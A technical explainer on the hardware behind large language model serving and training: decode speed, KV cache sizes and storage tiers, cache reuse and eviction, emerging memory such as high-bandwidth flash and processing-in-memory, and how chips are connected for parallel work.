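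The cloud company CoreWeave reports that 68 of its GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 produced 441,740 output tokens per second on MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark, while handling 16,384 requests at once. That averages 27 tokens per second per request and about 6,500 per GPU, which is at the slow, cheap end of the curve.

GPUs fall furthest short of the speed their memory would allow when they are run for the fastest responses. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* give the example of GLM-5, which reads about 21 GB of 4-bit weights per token. Eight B200 chips have a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s, enough for about 3,000 tokens per second for one user, but the fastest conventional result in August 2026 was 256 tokens per second. A GPU normally runs a decode step as a long series of small programs, and starting and synchronising them takes time that does not shrink when memory gets faster. In the step-time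 formula, this overhead acts like extra communication delay.

TileRT, a newer program, merges all of decode into a single program that stays on the GPU. It reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200 chips, even though it used 8-bit weights, which have twice as much data to read as 4-bit weights. At the time it could serve only one request at once, so it reached this speed with a batch size of one, at the extreme end of the trade-off between speed and cost.

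### Why fast decode has become more valuable

A person reading a chatbot's reply gains little from text that appears faster than they can read. Speed matters more with reasoning models and agents, because most of what they write is for their own use and the user waits for the result. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* gives the example of a 5,000-token output, which takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. An agent may go through dozens or hundreds of such steps, and each must finish before the next can start.

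Typical agent steps are shorter than that. At the median of 413 output tokens in the DeepSeek runs, going from 100 to 200 tokens per second saves about two seconds per request, or three and a half minutes over 100 consecutive requests. Whether that justifies 21 times the cost per token depends on who is waiting for the result. Time to first token and tool calls also add to the delay, and faster decoding doesn't shorten either.

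Some customers pay more for faster responses, and several providers sell them premium "fast modes". *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) attributes the extra speed to smaller batches on the same hardware, with the higher price making up for the lost throughput. SemiAnalysis also reports that Xiaomi and Z.ai already use TileRT on GPUs for their fast services, and that OpenAI and other leading developers are evaluating chips built for low latency.

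## How much memory does a long context need, and where is it kept?

In the previous section's example, 377 conversations of 4,096 tokens fitted on one TPU 8i. At 88,000 tokens, the median prompt length in the coding-agent runs, the same chip has room for only 17. Operators therefore move idle caches into cheaper, slower memory and bring them back when the conversations resume.

### The size of the cache

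In most models, the KV cache of a conversation takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

For each token, the cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every key-value head in every layer. The head dimension is the length of each vector. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. A token of English text is about four characters long, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger than the text.

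DeepSeek-V3 uses compressed attention. For each token, each of its 61 layers stores one list of 576 numbers in place of all the keys and values, so the formula no longer needs the number of heads or the factor of 2 for separate keys and values. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes.

| Model and number format | Per token | 128K tokens (131,072) | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
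| Llama 3.1 70B if all 64 heads had their own keys and values, 16-bit | 2.6 MB | 344 GB | 2.6 TB |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit | 328 KB | 43 GB | 328 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 8-bit | 164 KB | 21 GB | 164 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit | 70 KB | 9.2 GB | 70 GB |

Meta built Llama 3.1 for texts of up to 128K tokens, so its figure in the last column is hypothetical. Even at 128K tokens each, four conversations need more memory than the model's weights, which take up about 141 GB at 16 bits.

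Newer models need less memory. In *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of the 8-bit cache of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 open-weight model, for requests recorded from the coding agent Claude Code. The median request needed about 4.4 GB, and only one in ten needed more than 17 GB. The requests averaged 219,000 tokens, a length at which Llama 3.1 70B would need 36 GB at 8 bits.

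An operator can also store the cache in a smaller number format (KV quantisation). Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the cache. Going to 4 bits saves slightly less than another half, because such small numbers need extra scale factors. In the NVFP4 format that NVIDIA (2026) describes, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. The 128K-token Llama cache would shrink from 43 to 12 GB. Quantisation adds rounding error, and because the model rereads the stored keys and values for the rest of the conversation, short tests may not reveal the damage.

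### What training stores instead

Training has no KV cache to keep between requests, but it needs far more memory for each weight. A common recipe uses 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, at 16 bits;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, without which rounding would swallow very small updates;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps for each weight.

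For Llama 3.1 70B this comes to 1.1 TB, eight times the memory the weights need for serving. The amount varies with the training recipe, and the first section's estimate for a 13-billion-weight model works out at about 11 bytes per weight. Activations took up another 2.5 TB in that estimate, or roughly 190 bytes per weight, but this figure depends on the batch size and falls steeply if the system recomputes most of them.

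Engineers know before a training run how much memory it needs and can divide it evenly among the chips, and the activations are discarded once the backward pass has used them. During inference, a KV cache may sit idle for minutes while a person reads or a tool runs. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, studied recorded requests from chatbots, agents and other services. In the production and agent recordings, with 100 sessions open at once, paused sessions held between 27% and 96% of the cache memory that belonged to individual sessions. Paused caches need space but no bandwidth, so keeping them in HBM wastes the most expensive memory in the system.

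### From SRAM to shared storage

The table lists places where a cache can be kept, from nearest the arithmetic units to farthest. The Rubin and Vera figures come from NVIDIA's specifications. The flash card figures and most of the latencies come from a rough comparison by Ma and Patterson. The last column gives the time to read the 43 GB Llama cache once at peak bandwidth.

| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Read latency | Time to read 43 GB |
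|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | TPU 8i | 384 MB | About 22 times HBM on earlier TPUs | Nanoseconds | Does not fit |
| HBM | Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 10–100 ns | 2.2 ms |
| Host memory | Vera CPU, for two Rubin GPUs | Up to 1.5 TB | Up to 1.2 TB/s | 10–100 ns | 36 ms |
| Flash in the server | One flash card | 4 TB | 4 GB/s | Tens of microseconds | 11 s |
| Flash on the network | NVIDIA CMX | Petabytes per group of racks | 100 GB/s per storage processor | Not published | 0.43 s |
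| General shared storage | File or object storage | Expandable | Varies | Milliseconds | Varies |

**SRAM** holds whatever the chip is working on. Gupta and Mugazambi write that TPU 8i, with three times the SRAM of its predecessor, can host a larger KV cache entirely on the chip, and that its cores therefore spend much less time idle during decode with long contexts. They name no model or context length. If the cache could have all 384 MB to itself, one chip would hold:

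- about 1,170 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, or 2,340 at 8 bits;
- about 5,460 tokens of DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits, or 10,900 at 8 bits.

These figures are all for a single conversation, and none involves a long context by current standards. Google's statement is correct as a comparison with the older chip, but a long cache fits in SRAM only when many chips share it. At 128K tokens and 8 bits, one user's cache would need the SRAM of 12 chips for DeepSeek-V3 and 56 chips for Llama 3.1 70B. Without that sharing, HBM still has to deliver most of the cache for every token.

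HBM holds the weights and the caches of conversations that are currently producing tokens. NVIDIA gave Rubin the same 288 GB of HBM as its predecessor, the GB300, and raised the bandwidth instead. It put that bandwidth at up to 22 TB/s in July 2026 and at 19.2 TB/s in November. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, defends the unchanged capacity with the previous section's argument that extra users eventually slow one another down too much. Price is another reason to economise on HBM. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. In 2026 all memory prices rose sharply.

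**Host memory** is the cheaper DRAM attached to the server's CPU. In NVIDIA's newest racks, one Vera CPU serves two Rubin GPUs, which gives each GPU up to 750 GB, or 2.6 times its HBM. The two GPUs share the bandwidth, so each gets about one thirty-second of what its HBM delivers. Decoding directly from host memory would be slow, giving a single user with the 43 GB cache at most 28 tokens per second even with both GPUs' shares of the bandwidth. Host memory is better suited to storing idle caches. While an agent's tool runs, its cache can stay there and then return to HBM in a fraction of a second.

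**Flash** is the memory in solid-state drives (SSDs). It is slower still but stores far more for the same power, about 82 GB per watt compared with 1 GB for HBM in Ma and Patterson's comparison. Servers combine several drives to exceed the 4 GB/s of a single drive. Flash wears out with repeated writing, but Huang and colleagues point out that a finished piece of KV cache never changes, so the system writes it once and then only reads it.

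**Storage on the network** lets a conversation that began on one server continue on another. Conventional shared storage is poorly suited to this because it uses time and power to protect data against loss. A KV cache hardly needs that protection, since the model can recompute it from the text.

NVIDIA used this observation to design a new flash storage tier for KV caches, which it presented in January 2026 and now calls CMX. The tier leaves out replication and background consistency checks. In March, NVIDIA announced BlueField-4 STX, the rack design that houses CMX. NVIDIA describes STX as a reference architecture, meaning a blueprint from which storage companies build their own products. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) lists Dell, HPE and IBM among these companies and gives the second half of 2026 as the expected date.

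The BlueField-4 processor in an STX rack controls the flash drives, encrypts the data and sends it over an 800-gigabit Ethernet connection (100 GB/s). A second BlueField-4 in each GPU server requests the data. NVIDIA's serving software assigns each part of a cache to HBM, host memory, local flash or CMX, and tries to bring back the parts moved out of HBM before they are needed for decode. A full installation has 1,152 Rubin GPUs with 332 TB of HBM in total. One petabyte of CMX is about three times that, and would hold about 23,000 of the 43 GB caches.

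NVIDIA says CMX gives up to five times as many tokens per second as traditional storage and up to five times the power efficiency. It doesn't name the workload or the storage system used in the comparison, so the figures are hard to check or to apply to other installations.

### Paging

The length of a conversation can't be known in advance, so the simplest method is for the server to reserve one continuous stretch of memory for the longest text the model allows. On a chip with 288 GB, Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits leaves about 147 GB for caches, enough for three reservations of 43 GB. If each conversation stops at 1,500 tokens, about 99% of the reserved space stays empty.

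Serving programs such as vLLM avoid this by dividing the memory into small blocks, each of which holds the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens in all layers. A conversation gets a new block only when its last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records where each one is. The method is called PagedAttention because it resembles the way an operating system gives memory pages to programs. With blocks of 64 tokens, a conversation of 1,500 tokens takes up 24 blocks, or half a gigabyte, and leaves room for only 36 tokens unused. The same 147 GB then holds about 290 conversations instead of three.

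### Sharing prefixes

Requests that begin with the same text can share the blocks for it. Many requests share an opening because a service puts the same instructions before every conversation, and each new turn repeats everything that came before. The server checks how much of the new prompt it has already stored and runs prefill only on the rest.

The match must start at the first token. A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, because attention has mixed information from them into its list of numbers. Changing one token therefore makes the stored keys and values of every token after it unusable. If a developer puts the current time at the top of the instructions, later requests with a different time cannot reuse the keys and values of the text that follows.

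The hit rate is the share of prompt tokens, or of blocks, that the server has already stored. Huang and colleagues calculated the highest possible hit rate, with unlimited storage, for eight sets of recorded requests. Three came from Mooncake, the serving system of the Chinese chatbot Kimi, where the maximum was 37% for ordinary conversations and 55% for tool-using agents. The maximum ranged from 46% to 66% for four sets from Alibaba's Qwen services, and was 98% for Claude Code.

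Coding agents come close to this in practice. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that sessions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents took 95.7% of their prompt tokens from a cache. The rate was 97.5% after a tool result but only 84.4% after a user message. In one session, after the user was away for ten minutes, the next step had to process a large part of the context again.

An agent can call its model many times and still reuse little of its cache. Chen and colleagues ran a research agent that called its model about 40 times per task but could reuse at most 20% of its cache, because it divided the work among sub-agents that each began a separate, short text.

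### What to throw away

When a tier fills up, the server has to move some blocks to the next tier or delete them. It usually picks the blocks that have gone unused the longest, and some systems also delete any that have been idle for a set time. Neither rule takes into account whether the user is thinking or has left. For a Qwen chat service, Chen and colleagues found that deleting caches after one idle minute would preserve only 22% of the possible reuse within sessions. Waiting five minutes would preserve 73%, but finished conversations would then account for about half of the stored data, weighted by how long it stays in memory. They propose that the application notify the storage system when a session ends.

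Shared prefixes need a different rule because they remain useful after any one session ends. But most are rarely used. In seven of the 13 workloads where Chen and colleagues could identify individual blocks, 71–91% of the memory for shared blocks held blocks that at most five sessions ever used. These could move to flash with little downside.

*The KV Cache Working Set* (2026) describes a method that operators can use to decide how much storage to buy. The method goes through recorded requests and, each time a request reuses a block, counts how many different blocks the server has touched since that block was last used. A cache with room for fewer blocks than that would already have evicted it. One pass therefore gives the hit rate for every cache size, and the operator can pick the smallest size that reaches the target hit rate.

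### Fetch or recompute?

A server that has stored a cache in a slow tier can either fetch it or run prefill again. Leaving out attention and the initial delay, fetching is faster if the bandwidth exceeds

cache bytes per token × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × weights used per token).

A Rubin GPU performs 4 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. For Llama 3.1 70B, loading a stored cache is therefore faster than recomputing it above a threshold of 327,680 × 4 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (140 × 10⁹), or about 9.4 GB/s. A single flash card is too slow, but several together can be fast enough, and host memory is more than 100 times faster than the threshold. Although DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion weights per token, its much smaller cache lowers the threshold to 3.8 GB/s. Compressed attention reduces both the space a stored cache takes up and the bandwidth needed to fetch it.

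The advantage of fetching the cache over recomputing it grows with the length of the text. The cache grows in proportion to the text, but the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of its length, since each token interacts with all earlier ones. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) treats all of recomputation as quadratic, which overstates the growth for most prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, attention takes more arithmetic than the weights only beyond about 107,000 tokens. At 128K tokens, recomputing the cache takes at least 10 seconds on one Rubin GPU, while fetching it over a 100 GB/s connection takes 0.43 seconds. Fetching it from the single flash card takes 11 seconds, so by this length even that is nearly as fast as recomputing.

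Real systems reach neither peak arithmetic speed nor peak bandwidth, so the thresholds are only approximate. The formula also does not account for the arithmetic units that recomputing occupies, which could be processing another user's prompt.

A test by the server maker Supermicro (2026) shows how much time stored caches can save. With a model of 120 billion weights, lengthening the prompt from 30,000 to 130,000 tokens added 29.55 seconds to the time to first token when the system stored no caches, but only 0.377 seconds when it fetched them from network storage. An increase this small implies that nearly the whole prompt was already cached, so this is close to a best case.

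Results are worse under heavy load. Huang and colleagues replayed Claude Code requests on four NVIDIA B200 GPUs running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with Mooncake's software managing the stored caches. Prefill arithmetic took 2.0 seconds per request at every load. At the highest load, 0.6 requests per second, the first token took 12.3 seconds to arrive, of which 10.3 seconds were spent queueing, reading from flash and copying.

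The main problem was how the software used the drives, not the drives themselves. Mooncake copies data from flash into host memory and holds it there until the GPU has received all of it. With many long requests at once, that memory runs out, and the server may abandon the fetch and recompute blocks it already has on flash. The software also writes blocks to flash in the order host memory evicts them, which scatters each session's blocks across the drive. Reading them back takes many small reads, which are slow on flash.

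FlatCake, which Huang and colleagues built in response, writes large sessions directly to flash and keeps each layer's data together, so the GPU can start on the first layer while the rest is still arriving. On the Claude Code requests, its hit rate under load was 91.6%, compared with 71.1% for Mooncake and two other systems. The share of the prompt that the GPUs had to process fell from 28.9% to 8.4%, and throughput was up to 2.16 times as high. Unlimited storage would have raised the hit rate to 98.3%, so the GPUs still processed about five times as much of the prompt as they theoretically had to.

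## Which new memory technologies could speed up decode?

Faster decode needs more memory bandwidth, while larger models and longer texts need more capacity. HBM supplies both, but it is expensive and scarce. Chip designers are therefore considering stacked flash, memory with built-in processors, and memory stacked directly on logic.

### The pressure on HBM

Ma and Patterson found that until 2025, HBM became more expensive while ordinary DRAM became cheaper, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price per unit of bandwidth rose 35% for HBM from 2023 to 2025 and fell 55% for DDR4 from 2022 to 2025. They attribute HBM's price increase to taller stacks and denser dies, which are harder to manufacture and package. DRAM density is also growing more slowly. A fourfold increase used to take three to six years, but the one that began with the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than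 ten.

The memory shortage of 2026 interrupted the price trend. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported in December that HBM3E had previously cost four to five times as much as DDR5 server memory, and expected the gap to shrink. In June 2026, TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* put the two at nearly the same price, although HBM costs roughly three times as much to make. DRAMeXchange explains that HBM prices lagged behind the market because HBM makers set them once a year. Ma and Patterson expect the old trend to return in the long run.

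HBM prices are now catching up. ITHome's *TrendForce 预测* reports TrendForce's 18 November 2026 forecast that HBM4 will rise from $2.05 per gigabit this year to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027. The 288 GB on one Rubin GPU would then cost $6,900 to $12,700, up from about $4,700 today. TrendForce doesn't expect ordinary DRAM prices to fall before the end of 2027, but thinks flash prices could start falling in the second quarter. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

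### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is a stack of flash dies that sits in the same package as the processor, much like HBM. The table shows Ma and Patterson's rough comparison and adds the time it takes to read each memory in full. The HBF figures are design targets.

| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Power | Read latency | Smallest read | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
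| HBF stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | Under 80 W | Microseconds | 4,096 bytes | 0.31 s |
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 10–100 ns | 32 bytes | 0.03 s |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 10–100 ns | 64 bytes | 1.25 s |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | 10–100 ns | 64 bytes | 0.31 s |

A flash read is slow, so HBF gets its bandwidth by doing many reads at once. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each die has 25 sections that can work independently, so a stack of 16 dies can read 400 pages of 4,096 bytes at the same time. If each read takes a microsecond, the stack delivers 1.6 TB/s. Decode can tolerate the delay when the order of reads is predictable, because the chip can request data before it needs it.

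Writing to HBF is much harder than reading from it. Son and colleagues assume 100 microseconds to write a page, which limits writes to about 16 GB/s per stack. Flash also wears out, and even the most durable kind is reliable for only about 100,000 write cycles. Writing continuously at 16 GB/s would fill a stack in 31 seconds and wear it out in 36 days. Ma and Patterson therefore recommend HBF for model weights, which don't change during inference, and for slow-changing context such as a code database. They rule it out for KV caches that change with every token.

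The extra capacity is also less useful when a model has to read most of it for every token. If each token can take no more than 0.1 seconds, a stack can deliver at most 164 GB per step, about a third of what it holds. Mixture-of-experts models suit this memory better at small batch sizes, because each step leaves most experts unused.

Son and colleagues simulated GPUs in which HBF replaced seven of the eight HBM stacks. With eight GPUs and the 0.1-second limit, batches were 1.3 to 4.5 times as large as with HBM alone. But when they assumed 0.35 TB/s per stack, which is closer to the bandwidth of existing low-latency flash, batches were often smaller than with HBM alone, and up to 95% of the flash capacity went unused. The simulated systems also stored KV caches in flash, so in most cases the flash would have to endure far more than 100,000 write cycles over three years of use.

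Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *HBF Sucks?*, tested HBF for storing idle KV caches, a use that Ma and Patterson advise against. They simulated replacing servers' ordinary flash drives with HBF and replayed two-hour recordings of requests to Alibaba's Qwen services. Average response time rose 2- to 5.5-fold. The HBF took up space in the package, which halved the capacity and bandwidth of the GPU's faster memory, so the server could handle fewer requests at once. Making the flash 3.75 times faster changed response time by less than 1%. In all four recordings, the server wrote more data to HBF than it read back, because the blocks that users needed again mostly stayed in faster memory.

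Results are better when HBF holds weights and the GPU keeps all its HBM. *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (An, Li and Du, 2026) simulated four people chatting with Muse Spark Open, a Meta model with 816 billion weights. Ordinary servers needed 16 H200 GPUs, mainly to hold the weights, but with eight HBF stacks, two GPUs were enough. If a stack cost half as much as a GPU, the hardware would cost as much as six GPUs instead of 16.

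Across all the tests by An and colleagues, including designs that gave up some HBM, HBF reduced the number of GPUs needed in 98 of 468 comparisons, and 63 of those savings remained when each HBF stack was priced at half a GPU. HBF saved no GPUs for tool-using agents. When An and colleagues varied the hardware and software settings for 14 of the savings, only two remained under every variation. They also assumed 16-bit weights for every model, even those released with 8-bit weights, which makes memory capacity seem scarcer than it often is.

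Heat could keep real bandwidth below the target of 1.6 TB/s. *HBFSim* (2026) points out that flash is sensitive to temperature and would share a package with a hot GPU, so temperature determines the speed it can sustain. An and colleagues allow 20 W per stack, which limits reads to 281 GB/s, about a sixth of the target. At the energy per bit they assume, reading at the target speed would take more than 100 W, above the table's 80 W limit.

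HBF is not yet available to buy. In August 2026, SK Hynix and Sandisk published the first specification through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open hardware designs. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists three grades, with bandwidths of 0.38, 1.5 and 3.1 TB/s. Google and Tenstorrent have joined the effort, but TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* notes that NVIDIA, Samsung and Micron are not among the named participants. The same article reports that the industry expects a commercial launch between late 2027 and 2028.

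Sandisk has finished designing its first HBF die and expects to ship product samples in 2027, according to ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде*. Manufacturing is less certain because Sandisk makes its flash in a joint venture with Kioxia, which has stayed out of the HBF group and is developing a rival design. Kioxia's own low-latency flash has an average read time of 3 microseconds. Its first samples are due in March 2027, according to Business News This Week's *Kioxia to Unveil Next-Gen XL-FLASH Technology* (2026).

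### Processing in and near memory

A DRAM die is divided into many banks, which together can read far more data than the die's external connections can carry. According to *Sieve* (2026), the internal bandwidth can be ten times the external bandwidth or more. Processing in memory (PIM) puts small processors next to the banks, on the same die. For attention during decode, the system could send the new token's query to every bank that holds part of the KV cache. Each processor would compare the query with the keys in its own bank, and only small results would leave the memory.

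In processing near memory (PNM), the processors are on a separate die close to the memory. Some papers call both designs PIM, but Ma and Patterson distinguish them because the difference affects cost and software. They estimate that PIM delivers 5 to 10 times the standard bandwidth per watt and PNM 2 to 5 times, but they still prefer PNM for data centres.

Their main objection to PIM is that programmers must divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to exchange data. The 43 GB Llama cache from the previous section would need about 700 to 1,300 such pieces. With PNM, each piece can be 16 to 32 GB. PIM's processors are also slow and power-hungry because they are made with a process designed for DRAM, and they take up space that could have stored data. PNM can use ordinary memory at ordinary prices. Marvell already sells a PNM product, Structera A, which connects processors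 to standard DDR memory.

*Sieve*, which applies PIM to mixture-of-experts models, is more favourable to PIM. It argues that PIM has strong potential wherever memory bandwidth is the limit, and that the GPU can keep the work that needs more arithmetic. Splitting the work this way answers part of Ma and Patterson's objection, because the whole model doesn't have to run on PIM. But it also limits the gain. If attention takes half of each decode step, making attention 7.2 times faster shortens the whole step by only 43%.

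*AQPIM* (2026), which also favours PIM, ran into this limit. Its baseline PIM design had 7.2 times the memory bandwidth of a GPU, but once attention was faster, the feed-forward part and other work left on the GPU took up most of the decode time. Davies and colleagues also conclude that PIM is not competitive for large-scale serving. The case for PIM is therefore strongest where attention takes up most of the decode time, as it does with long texts and large caches. Ma and Patterson do consider PIM plausible on phones, which serve one user with a small model and have limited power.

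### Stacking memory on logic

HBM sits beside the processor, so all the connections between them cross the processor's edge. Stacking memory and logic vertically lets designers use the whole surface of the die, with more and shorter connections. Ma and Patterson describe two versions. The first, a form of processing near memory (PNM), adds processors to the logic die at the bottom of an HBM stack. It leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of two to three because data travels a shorter distance. The second is a custom design with denser connections, which could also raise bandwidth.

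Davies and colleagues' custom design has 30 TB/s of bandwidth but only 36 GB of memory. A chip can read its entire memory in 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 10.7 milliseconds for their HBM4 design, so it could generate tokens quickly even with its memory full. But at 8 bits, the weights of Llama 3 405B alone would need 12 such chips, which would have to exchange results in every layer.

Heat is the main physical obstacle because a stack has less surface for cooling the same components. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a lower clock speed and voltage, which decode can usually tolerate. Davies and colleagues' design has a break-even intensity of 75 FLOP per byte, but in their modeling, Llama 3 405B needs only 41 at a batch size of 32 with 128,000-token texts. The chip could therefore lose almost half its arithmetic speed without slowing this workload.

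Li and colleagues simulated DeepSeek-V3.2 on eight H100s with processors in the base of an HBM stack. Attention took 43% less time, but decode as a whole hardly changed because arithmetic in the experts, communication and queueing took as long as before. Median decode time differed by only 0.39% from that of a design with the processors under the flash, which had brought no gain on average. The recorded prompts typically had only about 600 to 4,500 tokens, so the benefit could be larger for coding agents, which tend to have longer prompts.

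Custom stacking is further from the market than HBF. Ma and Patterson's main industrial example is a concept AMD presented in 2023. They also warn that stacking ties the designs of memory and logic together, so the industry may need a standard interface between them.

### Would these technologies help training?

HBF is a poor fit for training, which constantly writes to memory. Each step changes every weight and its optimizer data. Rewriting a full stack would add about half a minute to every step, and the flash would wear out after about 100,000 steps. HBF is also a poor fit for activations, which change at every step. It could still help with post-training, where the weights stay fixed while the model generates many answers between updates.

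PIM and PNM would do little for training's large matrix multiplications, which are limited by arithmetic. They could speed up the optimizer's update, but that happens just once per step.

Stacking could reduce the power that training uses to move data. But its extra bandwidth would speed up training only slightly, and slowing the logic to limit heat would directly lengthen a training run. The custom design's small capacity would also be a handicap, since at 16 bytes per weight, training Llama 3.1 70B would take 32 of those 36 GB chips before storing any activations.

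## How should chips be connected for training and for inference?

Even with better memory, engineers have to spread a large model over many chips, which exchange data during every step. The way engineers divide the work determines what data the chips send, how much and how often. Large systems usually combine several of the methods below.

### Dividing the work

In data-parallel training, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. After the backward pass, the copies average their gradients, so they all make the same update and stay identical. Inference computes no gradients, so copies that serve users skip this step.

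In plain data parallelism, each chip must hold the whole model with its gradients and optimizer data. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion weights that needs 8.6 TB to store all this, more than the combined memory of 43 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of this data and fetches each layer's weights from the other chips shortly before it needs them.

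Tensor parallelism splits every weight matrix among several chips. Each chip calculates part of the product, and the chips then combine their parts.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips consecutive layers. A group sends its results only to the next group, so there is little traffic. But each token has to pass through all the groups in turn, so adding groups doesn't make a single user's reply faster.

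Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In each layer, a token's list of numbers travels to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it, and the results travel back. Any chip may have to send data to any other, a pattern called all-to-all.

| Method | What the chips send | How often | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per training step | 141 GB per copy (Llama 3.1 70B) |
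| Tensor parallelism | Partial results | Usually twice per layer | 16 KB per token each time (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Pipeline parallelism | Output of a group's last layer | Once per boundary between groups | 16 KB per token each time (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens' lists of numbers, out and back | Twice per layer | 189 KB per token per layer (DeepSeek-V3) |

The last three rows count the forward pass only. The backward pass in training roughly doubles that traffic.

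The right mix of parallelism methods depends on the links between chips. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 whose links NVIDIA slowed to comply with export rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the slower links, but can still use it in inference to shorten the time per output token. Expert parallelism let Wojdyla's team train a model with 535 billion weights instead of 360 billion, with the same number active per token, but the team had to drop 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts.

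### Delay and bandwidth

The time a message takes is roughly

delay + size ÷ bandwidth.

The delay is the fixed cost of sending even a single byte. The examples below assume 5 microseconds.

Suppose Llama 3.1 70B trains on 1,024 H100s, arranged as 16 copies of 64 chips. Each copy produces 141 GB of gradients, so each chip holds 2.2 GB, which it has to average with the gradients of its 15 counterparts in the other copies. One common method is the ring all-reduce, in which the 16 chips form a circle and pass pieces of data to their neighbours. The pieces go round once to add up the gradients and once more to distribute the totals. With N participants, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its data, so each chip here sends 4.1 GB, in 30 messages of 138 MB. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) also uses the factor 2(N − 1)/N to estimate bandwidth needs.

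For decode, Zhao and colleagues imagine a system in which each chip holds one of DeepSeek-V3's experts and handles 32 tokens at a time. A token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, and it goes to nine experts: eight that the model chooses and one that all tokens use. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, so for each layer a chip sends

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes = 6 MB.

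Messages are only 7 KB each on the way out and 14 KB each on the way back. Many travel at the same time, so the table includes one delay for each direction.

| Exchange | Data per chip | Total delay (µs) | Transfer at 50 GB/s (µs) | Transfer at 900 GB/s (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, one training step | 4.1 GB | 150 | 83,000 | 4,600 |
| Decode, one layer, 32 tokens per chip | 6 MB | 10 | 121 | 6.7 |
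| Decode, one layer, 1 token per chip | 0.19 MB | 10 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The slower link is a 400-gigabit network adapter like those in DeepSeek's servers, and the faster one is the link between GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 rack. Doubling the slower link's bandwidth would almost halve the transfer time for the gradients, while removing the delay would save 0.2%. For decode with one token per chip, the same doubling would save only 14%, because most of the time is delay. With 32 tokens per chip, decode depends mainly on bandwidth over the slower link and on delay over the faster one.

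Zhao and colleagues use the same numbers to calculate the maximum speed at which DeepSeek-V3 can reply. They assume that two half-batches take turns, one communicating while the other computes, so each of the 61 layers takes twice the transfer time. The ceiling is then 67 tokens per second per user over the slower link and about 1,200 over the faster one, leaving out delay. Delay matters more on the faster link. Adding 5 microseconds in each direction lowers the slower link's ceiling by 8%, to about 63, and the faster link's by 60%, to about 490.

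Training can overlap much of its communication with computation because the software knows in advance which data each chip will need. In the Llama example, a batch of four million tokens takes at least 1.7 seconds of arithmetic, and the 83 milliseconds of gradient exchange can overlap with the backward pass. Tensor parallelism requires more communication. If all 64 chips in a copy of the model used it, they would have to combine 1.3 TB of partial results per step, so engineers run tensor parallelism over the fastest links.

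NVIDIA's newest training software requests weights separately for each matrix multiplication instead of for a whole block of the model, so more of the transfers happen during arithmetic. According to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), NVIDIA used it to train a model with two trillion weights. Each GPU kept 98.2% of its speed when the number of GPUs rose from 4,096 to 12,288.

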